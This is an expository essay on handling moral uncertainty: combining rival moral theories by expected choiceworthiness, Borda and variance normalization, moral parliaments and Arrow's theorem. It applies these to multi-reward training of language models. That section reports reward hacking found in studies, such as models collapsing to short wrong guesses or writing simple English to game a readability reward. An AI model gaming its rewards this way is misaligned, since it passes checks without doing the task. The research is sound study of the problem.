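Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward number could mean morally. It could represent a reason for or against an action. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but see a child drowning on the way, you should save the child. The promise still counts for something, which is why you would apologize afterwards. A single reward for saving the child gives only the net result of these separate reasons.

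Knoks and Slavkovik assess two systems that use more than one reward function. In the first, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, a program learns one policy for scoring points in Pac-Man and another from demonstrations in which the player avoids eating ghosts. A third component chooses which policy to follow at each moment, and a setting acts as an exchange rate between scoring points and avoiding ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the rewards behind the second policy mix game points with moral penalties, which leaves no separate moral standard for judging the program's behaviour.

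Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give their agents a vector of rewards, one for each value, in order of importance. The agent maximizes the first reward, then uses the second to choose among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. Multiplying any reward by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, so this method removes the dependence on scale. Its drawback is that the smallest gain in a more important value outweighs any loss in a less important one.

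Knoks and Slavkovik object to using the same order of importance in every situation. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise, but a promise could matter more than some smaller benefit to the child. They also object to counting the agent's task as one of the ethical values. If the task isn't last in the order, the agent will sometimes sacrifice a moral value to do the task better.

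### Training language models on several rewards

Developers of language models face a similar choice about scale. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

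Training often uses more than one reward. The model Kimi k1.5, for example, learned from automatic checks of correctness, a reward model trained to judge answers, and a length reward with its own weight, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Most such rewards measure properties such as whether code runs or whether an answer is short, and are not moral theories. Even helpfulness and safety, which *GD²PO* (2026) combines, are desirable qualities rather than rival accounts of what is right.

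The usual method adds up the rewards and then normalizes the sum. The alternative normalizes each reward first:

Advantage of answer j = Σₖ (rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ)

Here rₖⱼ is answer j's score on reward k. This method is narrow variance normalization, with the prompt as the decision and the model's answers as the options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that engineers can select it with one setting in TRL, a widely used training library. The guide also describes GOPO, which uses only the rank order of the answers because reward models learn from comparisons and the size of their scores may mean little. Adding up these ranks over several rewards would be the Borda rule.

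In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When the rewards were added before being normalized, readability dominated the sum because it varied more between answers. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only simple English, with a readability score of 0.99. When the researchers normalized each reward before adding them, that model wrote Japanese. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% when the rewards were added first. The researchers also prove that, with separate normalization, changing the unit or zero point of any reward leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

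Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found another problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a model writes two answers, which are scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1 each. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the spread of the summed rewards removes the difference. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so the better answer has a stronger effect on training.

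GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then rescales the totals across a whole batch of prompts. Its developers trained a small DeepSeek model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). On problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, the model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 23.1% when they added the rewards before normalizing them. It had scored 29.8% before training, when over 90% of its answers exceeded the limit. GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

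### An exchange rate that moves during training

Separate normalization makes the original units irrelevant, but the exchange rate between rewards then depends on how often the model earns each one. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which one is correct and eight are short. The standard deviation is about 0.24 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, so being correct raises an answer's advantage about twice as much as being short. If eight are correct and one is short, the ratio is reversed. If all 16 are correct, correctness has no effect on the advantages for that prompt. The exchange rate therefore changes as the model learns, even if its designers value a correct answer as much as before.

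GDPO also did less well in later experiments. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and brevity and tested it on five sets of maths problems. Average accuracy was 39.0% when they added the rewards before normalizing, 38.8% when they normalized each reward separately, and 13.4% with GDPO. GDPO differs from plain separate normalization mainly in the batch step, which Liu and colleagues included because training occasionally failed without it.

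Jiang and colleagues did best with their own method, DVAO, which reached 42.2% with nearly every answer within the length limit. It multiplies each normalized reward by that reward's standard deviation, which cancels the earlier division:

Advantage of answer j = Σₖ wₖ(rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / Σₖ wₖσₖ

Here wₖ is the weight the developers give reward k, and σₖ is its standard deviation. The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so DVAO ranks the answers as the weighted sum of raw rewards does and changes only the size of the training step. Doubling all of one reward's values doubles its influence relative to the others, so DVAO, the most accurate method in this experiment, again depends on scale.

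Other methods put more weight on rewards that are lagging. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weights during training according to each reward's shortfall, volatility and recent progress. *RVPO* (2026) penalizes uneven scores and outperforms GDPO on a health benchmark, with up to 17 criteria at once. But identifying the lagging reward requires comparing the rewards' levels. This is easy when every criterion is scored on the same scale, but moral theories don't come with a common scale.

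### Putting one reward first

Separate normalization also fails when one reward is much easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* for an idealized version of GRPO. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward but is never correct, while a full attempt is correct 90% of the time but never short. With equal weights, the guess earns 1 and the attempt earns 0.9 on average. Training then converges on guessing, even if the model attempts nearly every problem at first. In their experiments, a model trained on the sum of both rewards answered a question about remainders incorrectly in eight tokens. Methods that normalized each reward separately collapsed in the same way.

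In this example, the full attempt is better than guessing only if a correct answer is worth more than about 1.11 times as much as a short one. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the length reward's weight to a half had little effect on how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a larger DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

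Li and colleagues also reward brevity only when the answer is correct. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four tries, compared with 22% when they added the rewards. In their idealized model, the full attempt wins for any positive weight on brevity, so the exact weight no longer affects the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reaches the same practical conclusion from its training log, in which none of four runs with separate normalization beat a method that put correctness first.

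This requires developers to know which reward should come first. Li and colleagues choose it by briefly training a model on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes the model least, since rewards that are easy to exploit tend to cause large changes. The test picked correctness in every setting they tried. But it would be a poor way to choose between utilitarianism and deontology, because how closely a language model already follows a moral theory is not evidence that the theory is true.

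## Which formal requirements could decide between methods?

A designer who cannot find the right exchange rate could instead list requirements that a good method should meet and reject the methods that break them. Social choice theorists often work this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they now study trade-offs between requirements and look for sets of requirements that only one procedure satisfies.

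MacAskill and colleagues argue for the Borda rule when theories only rank options. They appeal mainly to Updating Consistency, the condition that raising one's credence in a theory should not make the verdict worse by that theory's standard. All Condorcet methods, which choose the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes if there is one, violate this condition. In their example, a military commander must get aid through enemy territory. One Condorcet method, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, selects arming her soldiers more heavily. After she hears arguments for a strict non-consequentialist theory and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4, the method selects bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks below heavier arms.

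The Borda rule passes this test. It is also the only rule of its type that declares a tie whenever, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one. The tie condition is open to doubt, however. If an agent has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A, the condition makes all three options equally good, although B is never worst. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) objects that the Borda rule implicitly turns rankings into quantities. He proposes a Condorcet method that he thinks mostly avoids MacAskill's objection.

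### Arrow's theorem with theories as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some attractive requirements cannot all hold at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists five conditions, which become these when theories replace voters:

- The result is always a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
- The method works for any rankings the theories might give.
- If every theory ranks A above B, so does the result.
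- No single theory's ranking always prevails.
- The result for A and B depends only on how the theories rank A and B.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle, as narrow normalization does. The Borda rule violates the last condition, because an option ranked between A and B widens the gap between their scores. My Favourite Theory always lets one theory prevail. This is easier to defend than always letting one voter prevail, because a theory cannot be wronged and credences are rarely equal. Someone with 99% credence in one theory might reasonably let it settle nearly everything.

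Arrow's condition differs from the requirement that adding an unwanted option should not change the choice. Broad normalization can meet that requirement and still violate Arrow's condition, because if a theory scored some remote option differently, the theory's spread would change, and the result for A and B might change too.

Arrow's conditions let a method use only rankings, but his theorem also applies to methods that use scores if theories share no unit and the result for A and B can depend only on the scores of A and B. Scores of 10 and 4 for A and B can represent the same theory as scores of 1 and 0, so under these conditions the scores show only which option the theory ranks higher.

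A gap can only be called large in comparison with something else. Range and variance normalization compare it with other gaps in the same theory, which violates the last condition. MEC compares it with gaps in other theories. With a fixed exchange rate, MEC meets the numerical versions of all five conditions, but only by assuming the comparison between theories that sceptics reject.

An agent can also partly avoid the problem by following a theory drawn at random, with odds equal to her credences. No theory then always prevails, and she never chooses an option that every theory ranks below another. But the draw can still be much worse than a compromise on every theory. In the earlier example, both theories score the compromise at 99, while a draw with equal odds has an expected score of only 50 on each.

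We can also relax the demand that a method work for any rankings. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) prove that many well-known voting rules choose the same option when preferences have a suitably regular structure. A designer could then defend that option by citing the virtues of all these rules. But their model combines people's preferences, and we have less reason to expect such regularity from moral theories. The three theories in the earlier hiring example already produce a cycle, in which majorities of credence favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

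### A plan that every theory considers worse

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, recommended My Favourite Theory partly because they held that it gives consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later turned against it because of the same consistency requirement.

In the earlier case, an agent is evenly split between two theories and knows that a newly published argument will favour one of them, raising her credence in it to, say, 60%. She must then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she plans to take the risky option whichever theory the argument favours.

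To evaluate this plan on theory 1, assume that theory 1 is true. The probability that the argument supports it is then

0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6

and the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on theory 2. Always choosing the compromise is worth 4 on both. Before she reads the argument, she can therefore be certain that her plan is the worse one, whichever theory is true. With two options, the Borda rule and narrow range and variance normalization lead her to the same plan. Drawing a theory at random does slightly better, at 3.64, but still loses on both theories.

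MEC avoids the plan at any fixed exchange rate r. If theory 1 gains, the risky option wins only when 0.6 × r × 1 exceeds 0.4 × 3, so a unit on theory 1 must count as more than two units on theory 2. If theory 2 gains, a unit on theory 1 must count as less than half a unit on theory 2. No single rate satisfies both conditions, so an agent who takes the risky option each time is in effect changing her exchange rate between decisions. Gustafsson concludes that MEC might be the best approach even if every rate is arbitrary, provided the agent keeps to one.

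The case may seem contrived because the stakes depend on which theory gains, so Gustafsson removes this feature by adding a coin toss. The compromise is now worth 6 on both theories. The risky option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the coin determines which is which. An agent who follows the stronger theory takes the risky option only when it is worth 7 on that theory. Her plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on each theory, which is still less than the 6 from the compromise.

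A critic might also question the 60% figure, since the truth of a moral theory doesn't obviously affect what philosophers publish. But My Favourite Theory still fails the test at 50%, where its plan in the original case falls to 3. MEC would also fail in cases where it seems right. Suppose the argument will raise a theory to 75%. One option is worth 5 on the stronger theory and 1 on the weaker, and the other is worth 2 on the stronger and 6 on the weaker. With equal units, MEC picks the first option by 4 to 3. Computed at 50%, however, the plan of following MEC is worth 3 on each theory, while the opposite plan is worth 4.

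A more promising reply is to choose a plan at the start and keep to it. At 50–50, neither theory ranks the doubly risky plan first, and the Borda rule applied to all four plans selects the compromise in both cases. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point special. The second objection is weaker for someone who designs a machine, because she does choose its policy at a particular time. The first still applies, since she may learn something about ethics after the machine is in use.

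Gustafsson thinks that no method without an exchange rate can solve the problem. After the argument arrives, such a method can use little more than the facts that two theories disagree and that one has slightly more credence. If it follows the theory with more credence and ignores options that are no longer open, it produces the losing plan.

### Voting under the threat of a lottery

Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament in which the theories' delegates can negotiate before voting, suggest new options and trade votes on one issue for votes on another. The delegates believe that a lottery will then decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

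Suppose theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

Under majority rule, theory 1's delegates could impose A. But if a lottery decides and all the delegates vote for their favourites, A has a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The lottery is worth 6 on theory 1 and 4 on theory 2. C is worth more on both, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it. They would not all agree on an option worth 5 on both theories, because theory 1's delegates would prefer the lottery.

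The imaginary delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This prevents an option with almost no support from winning by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that these delegates never do.

The parliament needs no exchange rate between theories and resists fanaticism, because multiplying all of theory 2's scores by a million would not change the outcome. MEC, by contrast, chooses C only if one unit on theory 1 counts as between 0.48 and 1.11 units on theory 2. Newberry and Ord use a graph of the options' scores to show that MEC can never select a compromise that lies below the straight line from A to B. They suggest that some parliaments could. Their own parliament probably could not if delegates care about expected scores, because every lottery between A and B lies on that line, and at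 least one theory's delegates would prefer the lottery to an option below it.

The method helps little when delegates have nothing to trade. In Gustafsson's case, the delegates of the theory that has just gained credence expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 from the lottery, so they reject the compromise worth 4, and their 60 votes secure the risky option. If the parliament had met before the argument arrived and decided both possible choices together, the delegates would have agreed on the compromise, because a lottery between the theories' favourite plans was worth only 3.7 according to each theory. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this drawback of separate sessions, but also that a single session covering a whole life would be too complex to give practical guidance. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to take to the parliament.

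In Newberry and Ord's own example, Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her moral parliament, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 believe eating pork is forbidden. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry. But the 40 human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, because Kira would enjoy it least. The threat of a lottery therefore gives them no reason to vote for it.

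Suppose the delegates strike no deal, and the 20 who oppose pork vote for the curry. Pork pie then gets 40 votes, linguine 30 and curry 30, so Kira orders the pork pie, which 60 delegates oppose. In a real lottery, splitting their votes between the other dishes would not hurt those 60, since the chance of pork would be 40% either way. Splitting hurts them here only because, secretly, the dish with the most votes wins. Without the curry, linguine would win by 60 to 40, so the parliament can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

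### How the methods compare

The entries below assume that credences are the same for every option in a decision and that a theory's scores don't depend on which other options are available.

| Requirement | MEC, fixed rate | My Favourite Theory | Borda rule | Variance, narrow | Variance, broad | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto condition | Yes: a better score on every theory gives a higher total | Yes: the favourite theory shares the preference | Yes: a higher rank on every theory gives a higher score | Yes: it is MEC at one rate per decision | Yes: it is MEC at one lasting rate | Yes: delegates gain nothing by voting for the worse option |
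| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes: other totals stay the same | Yes: the favourite theory's ranking stays the same | No: MacAskill and colleagues' hiring case | No: a new option changes the spread | Yes, if the scale is already fixed | No: a losing option can split the vote |
| Stakes sensitivity | Yes: gaps count in full | No: only one theory's ranking counts | No: only ranks count | Partly: relative gaps count, but not with two options | Yes, relative to a theory's usual stakes | Partly: delegates can trade votes across decisions |
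| Resistance to fanaticism | No: huge stakes outweigh tiny credence | Yes: stakes don't count | Yes: stakes don't count | Yes: enlarging all of a theory's scores has no effect | Partly: unusually high stakes can still dominate | Yes: credence alone sets the number of delegates |
| Willingness to compromise | At some rates only | No: it takes the favourite theory's best option | Often, but it ignores how good the compromise is | Depends on the rate it sets | Depends on the rate it sets | Yes, if all delegates prefer the compromise to the lottery |
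| Consistency over a sequence | Yes, while the rate is fixed: Gustafsson | No: Gustafsson | No: Gustafsson | No: Gustafsson | Yes, while the scale is fixed | Only if it decides everything together: Newberry and Ord |
| Computability | Easy once there is a rate | Easiest, given a way to count theories | Easy: needs rankings and a list of options | Moderate: needs scores and a list of options | Hard: needs all the decisions the agent might face | Hard: needs a forecast of the negotiations |

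My Favourite Theory passes the Pareto test only in the weak form used here. If the favourite theory ranks two options equally and another theory ranks one of them higher, the simple version permits either option. MacAskill and colleagues count this as a flaw, but a fixable one. Gustafsson and Torpman's version lets less credible theories break the tie.

Newberry and Ord are more optimistic about computability than the table would suggest. They think imagining a debate may bring people closer to the ideal choice than trying to calculate expected choiceworthiness. That may be true of a person deciding what to eat, but a programmer would have to specify the negotiation explicitly.

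### Which requirements to give up

All six methods meet the Pareto condition within a single decision, so it does little to decide between them. The conditions further down the table conflict more seriously. Only methods with a lasting exchange rate are consistent over a sequence of separate decisions, and those are also the methods that an extreme theory can dominate. This overlap is probably not a coincidence. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that, under factual uncertainty, every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. They regard some inconsistency as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism.

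How much this inconsistency matters depends on how often the agent chooses. Someone who makes one unusual decision can tolerate a method that would give inconsistent verdicts over a series of choices. A machine that decides thousands of times a day would run into the problem repeatedly, so its designer has good reason to fix a scale and keep it, even if the scale is partly arbitrary. The designer then needs another defence against fanaticism, such as a cap on extreme scores.

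The number of options matters too. With only two, no third option can serve as a compromise, and the methods without a lasting exchange rate mostly follow the majority of credence. The designer must then either ignore the stakes or defend at least a rough exchange rate. With many options, compromise becomes valuable, and she might accept some dependence on irrelevant alternatives to get it. That is reasonable for a committee with a fixed shortlist but riskier for a machine that generates its own list, as a car's planning software does.

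If the theories are comparable, as two views about the moral weight of fish may be, there is little reason to give up stakes sensitivity, so MEC is the natural choice. If the theories only rank options, they contain no information about stakes, so the Borda rule's insensitivity to stakes is no disadvantage. The choice is hardest for an agent that must act repeatedly on theories that have scores but no common unit. Broad variance normalization does best in the table for such an agent, but computing it requires forecasting every decision the agent will face.

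## Can a designer justify the choice to the people it affects?

Suppose a hospital's software must give the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients. Treatment would add 30 years to Maria's life and 10 to Leo's, but Leo is much sicker. The designers have 60% credence in a theory that counts only years of life gained, which favours Maria by 20 years. They have 40% credence in a theory that puts the sickest first, which favours Leo by 10 points on its own scale. Weighted by credence, the case for Maria is 0.6 × 20 = 12 years. If one point counts as r years, the case for Leo is 0.4 × 10 × r = 4r years. Leo gets the bed if a point counts as more than three years, and Maria gets it if less.

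Anyone who loses out can ask why the designers chose that rate. Leo's family would take little comfort in hearing that the method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Report, correction or convention

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list three possible aims of a normalization: to represent how theories really compare, to depart from the true comparison so that some theories don't dominate, or to set a convention for theories that don't compare at all.

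They explain the difference using people instead of theories. One person might believe that the gap between the best and worst outcomes really is equally large for everyone. Another might think that a "utility monster", a person with extremely strong preferences, has more at stake than others, but scale those preferences down so that one person doesn't control what society does. A third might deny that there is any fact about whose preferences are stronger, and use equal scales just to reach an agreement. All three could use range normalization, so we can't tell their reasons from the formula alone.

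If Leo loses the bed, the explanation designers can give him depends on their purpose. Designers who offer a report are telling him that a point really is worth less than three years. That is a moral claim, so they need moral evidence, such as judgements about cases where the two theories overlap. A formula that equalizes the theories' variances is evidence only if there is some reason to think the true variances are equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how the theories actually compare.

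Designers who offer a correction admit that Leo's claim may be stronger than their scale shows. They would have a good reason to limit the influence of a theory with one-in-a-million credence under which 10^100 lives are at stake, but they would struggle to give Leo that reason, because the theory on his side has 40% credence. A cap on extreme scores is a better way to limit such extreme theories than a rule that rescales every theory, because the cap doesn't affect ordinary disagreements.

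Designers who treat the normalization as a convention make no claim about whose case is stronger, only that they needed a rule and picked this one. Leo can reply that a different rule would have given him the bed, so the justification has to rest on how they picked theirs. It helps if they chose the rule before they knew who would need a bed, applied it to everyone, and had reasons for it other than liking its results.

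### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

The usual argument for equalizing scales is the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal say. The aim is neutrality between theories, so that an agent's method does not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to a theory she is very confident in, whichever theory that is.

The objection was that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. One could perhaps be unfair to Kantianism by giving it too little credence, but not by letting it lose in a calculation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that giving theories equal say may be irrelevant to how they actually compare, but clearly matters for the other two purposes.

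The reply works better for a convention than for a correction. If there are no true stakes to misrepresent, it is natural to treat theories alike unless there is a reason not to, and this argument doesn't need the idea of fairness to theories. A designer who makes a correction believes that more is at stake under some theories than others, and so needs a reason to ignore the difference. Preventing fanaticism is such a reason, but it supports limiting extreme theories rather than making all theories equal.

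Equal say is also ambiguous, so a designer who tells the public that every theory has an equal say has already chosen what "equal" means. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define equal say formally in two ways and prove which normalization methods follow from each definition under assumptions they consider reasonable. One definition can lead to range, variance or median-deviation normalization, depending on the further assumptions, and the other can lead to variance or mean-absolute-difference normalization. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that follows from both.

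As with the Dutch commuters, the objection is much weaker when theories stand in for people. But giving views an equal say can still be unfair to the people who hold them. Suppose a hospital faces 100 policy decisions, each with two options. A tenth of its patients care about only one decision, whether to keep offering a certain procedure, and they want the hospital to stop. The other 90% want to keep the procedure, and care equally about all 100 decisions.

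Under narrow variance normalization, the minority loses 90 to 10. Under broad variance normalization, the minority's view has a small average variance because it is indifferent to 99 of the decisions. Dividing by the square root of that average gives it a gap of 20 on the procedure, compared with 2 for the majority's view. The minority then wins by 0.1 × 20 = 2 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Both methods equalize the two views' variances, so the goal of giving the views equal say doesn't settle whether it is fair to other patients for the hospital to let a small group win on the one issue it cares about.

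### Bogosian's uncertain machines

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that engineers should respond to moral disagreement by designing machines that are themselves uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) summarize two of his reasons in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. First, disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and can turn a design problem into an ideological conflict. Second, a machine built on a single theory will probably follow the wrong one. In a survey of philosophers that Takeshita and colleagues cite, 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. If each theory's chance of being right equaled its share of support, a machine built on the most popular theory would still have a 63% chance of being wrong.

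Bogosian's algorithm follows MacAskill's work. It first merges theories that share a scale and gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options. It then applies variance normalization and MEC. It measures the standard deviation over a "general set" of representative actions, so the result reflects whether the present choice is important by a theory's usual standards. This is a form of broad normalization.

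People who disagree about ethics might all accept such a machine because it takes each of their views into account, but its neutrality depends on its inputs. In the hospital case, suppose the theory that counts years has a standard deviation of 10 years over the general set. If the theory that puts the sickest first has a standard deviation of 2 points, one point counts as five years and Leo gets the bed. If its standard deviation is 5 points, one point counts as two years and Maria gets it. These standard deviations depend on which actions are chosen as representative, so whoever chooses those actions may decide which patient is treated.

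Takeshita and colleagues had to make several such choices when they implemented the idea. They trained three language models on judgements about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue, and gave the theories equal weight. Because representative actions are hard to select, they measured each standard deviation over the options in the present decision, which turned Bogosian's broad method into a narrow one. They also point out that developers can read a model's output in two ways. If a model gives one act an 80% probability of being wrong and another 60%, developers can keep that difference, or they can count both acts as wrong, so that the theory no longer favours either.

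Crowdworkers had judged the "utilitarian" examples in the training data by the well-being of the person described, rather than of everyone affected, so a utilitarian could reasonably deny that the resulting model represented her view at all.

In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge raise more basic doubts about Bogosian's approach. It seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being that theory, which many moral theorists would dispute. They also think the mathematical method suits absolutists less well than consequentialists, who are more open to pragmatic compromise. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong may not consider a machine neutral just because it gives her view 31% of the weight.

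They add that asking whether a way of combining theories is fair may presuppose a shared idea of fairness. They suggest that the question is by then a political one about how to settle the claims of people who support different theories. This describes well what designers do when they adopt a convention.

### Letting people decide

If the question is political, designers could put it to the people affected. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how AI developers handle conflicting human feedback. Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train models on human ratings, often without treating this as a form of voting. If they used an explicit rule to combine these judgements, others could at least examine its properties.

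According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasize two such properties. Independence of clones means that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the outcome. This would rule out the earlier result in which a bystander's verdict changed because she could flick a switch left or right. Strategy-proofness means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, which matters more here because patients and doctors, unlike theories, can misreport.

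Baum and Slavkovik regard both properties as relatively uncontroversial, but they argue that voting cannot replace moral reasoning. Designers must still decide who takes part, how to measure people's views and which rule combines them, and each of these is a moral decision. They illustrate how much the rule matters with a content-moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War.

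| Option | Protecting the child's dignity | Public access | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | + | neutral | − |
| Keep the photograph | − | + | + |

If the system counts pluses, keeping the photograph wins two to one. If it judges each option only by its most decisive factor, the options tie when the historical record is decisive for removal and the child's dignity is decisive for keeping, because both then get a minus. A rule that requires two pluses permits only keeping the photograph, and a rule that rejects any option with a minus permits neither. This example combines values rather than votes, but voting rules can differ just as much, as they did in the hiring and retrial cases.

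Baum and Slavkovik also question anonymity, the requirement that the outcome not depend on who holds which view. A doctor's judgement may deserve special authority in medical triage. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block such images, and a vote among all users would override her on a matter that is arguably hers to decide. The designer could let each user set the exchange rate on a personal device, but could not do this for the hospital bed, because Maria and Leo would set different rates.

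Baum and Slavkovik are right that no voting rule is morally neutral, but they don't conclude that designers should give up on voting. Voting has an advantage over statistical normalization, because Leo could have voted on the hospital's priorities before he fell ill, whereas a formula based on variances gives him no part in the decision. A vote would at least mean that the designers had not imposed their own preference, though it would not prove that the rule was right, since a majority can adopt an unjust one.

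### Estimating a rate from people's answers

Ecoffet and Lehman suggested inferring exchange rates from experts' judgements about cases. For the hospital, researchers could ask a doctor to assume that both theories are equally likely. They would describe one patient whose claim is 10 points stronger because he is sicker, and another who would gain more years. They would then raise the difference in years until the doctor had no preference between the two patients.

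If she reaches that point at 40 years, the two sides balance:

0.5 × 40 = 0.5 × 10 × r

so one point counts as four years. A second question can test this estimate. If the doctor supposes instead that the theory counting years has 80% credence, a rate of four predicts a toss-up at 10 years, because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 10 × 4. If she again says 40, no fixed rate fits both answers, and MEC is a poor description of how she thinks.

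The harder problem is that people may not set aside their own credences when they answer. Suppose the doctor has only 20% credence in the theory that counts years, and relies on that figure without realizing it. Her toss-up at 40 years then means that 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10 × r, so one point counts as one year rather than four. Leo would get the bed under the first estimate, and Maria would get it under the second. Researchers can infer only the combination of credences and exchange rates from answers about what to do, so they need a separate way to measure one of them.

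The researchers must also combine answers from people who disagree. Suppose half of the respondents say that a point is worth one year and half say eight. The average is 4.5 years per point, which favours Leo. If the researchers instead record how many points a year is worth, the answers are 1 and 0.125, which average 0.5625 points per year. That is about 1.8 years per point, which favours Maria. This is the two-envelopes problem again. With an odd number of respondents, the median gives the same rate either way, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle.

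Who should be surveyed about the rate depends on its purpose. If the rate is meant to capture how two moral theories truly compare, the best respondents are people with good moral judgement, whether or not the decision affects them, so a survey of patients would be weak evidence. If the rate is a convention, the people who must live with it have a stronger claim to be asked, and a survey of ethicists would be an odd way to justify it to patients.

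### When the method is uncertain too

A designer may also be unsure which of these methods to use. She could give each method a credence and combine their verdicts, but she would need another method to do that, and might be unsure of that one too. *Should You Look Before You Leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls this the Guidance Regress Problem. Someone who offers a rule for handling moral uncertainty may have to defend it with a higher rule, and the two rules can give conflicting advice.

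Robinson's *The AI-design regress* (2025) shows that AI designers face a similar regress if they want to avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about both decisions and methods. She considers the existing proposals for where to stop it either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

One reply is that the regress can settle on an answer without reaching a level where the designer is certain. Suppose an option scores 0 on one moral theory and 1 on another, and the designer has 50% credence in each. She is also evenly split between MEC and a more cautious method, which averages the option's expected score with its lowest score. The option scores 0.5 under MEC and 0.25 under the cautious method. She then treats these two values as the uncertain scores and applies both methods again.

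| Level | Value under MEC | Value under the cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach one third. She can therefore value the option at one third without being sure of either method.

This result requires that the designer consider only a finite number of methods and have the same credences in them at every level. Each method must also give a value for every possible set of scores, and a small change in the scores must produce only a small change in the value. Finally, when the possible values of an option differ, its overall value must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest.

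Maximin violates the last condition because it always takes the lowest value. Suppose an option scores 1 with 99% credence and 0 with 1%, and the designer has 99% credence in MEC and 1% in maximin at every level. The option's value under MEC is 0.99 at the first level, 0.9801 at the second and about 0.37 at the hundredth, and keeps falling towards zero. A method with 1% credence eventually determines the decision, which is fanaticism about methods instead of moral theories.

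The argument also assumes that all the scores are on one scale from the start. It can help a designer who has an exchange rate but is unsure how cautious to be. If she is unsure about the exchange rate, she has no common scale on which the values could converge. The Borda rule doesn't meet the conditions either, because a tiny change in one score can swap two options' ranks.

Bogosian himself answers the regress more modestly, accepting that a machine will make some errors and arguing that there is no alternative. Boddington and colleagues reply that keeping a human in the loop is a familiar alternative.

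### Acting before the question is settled

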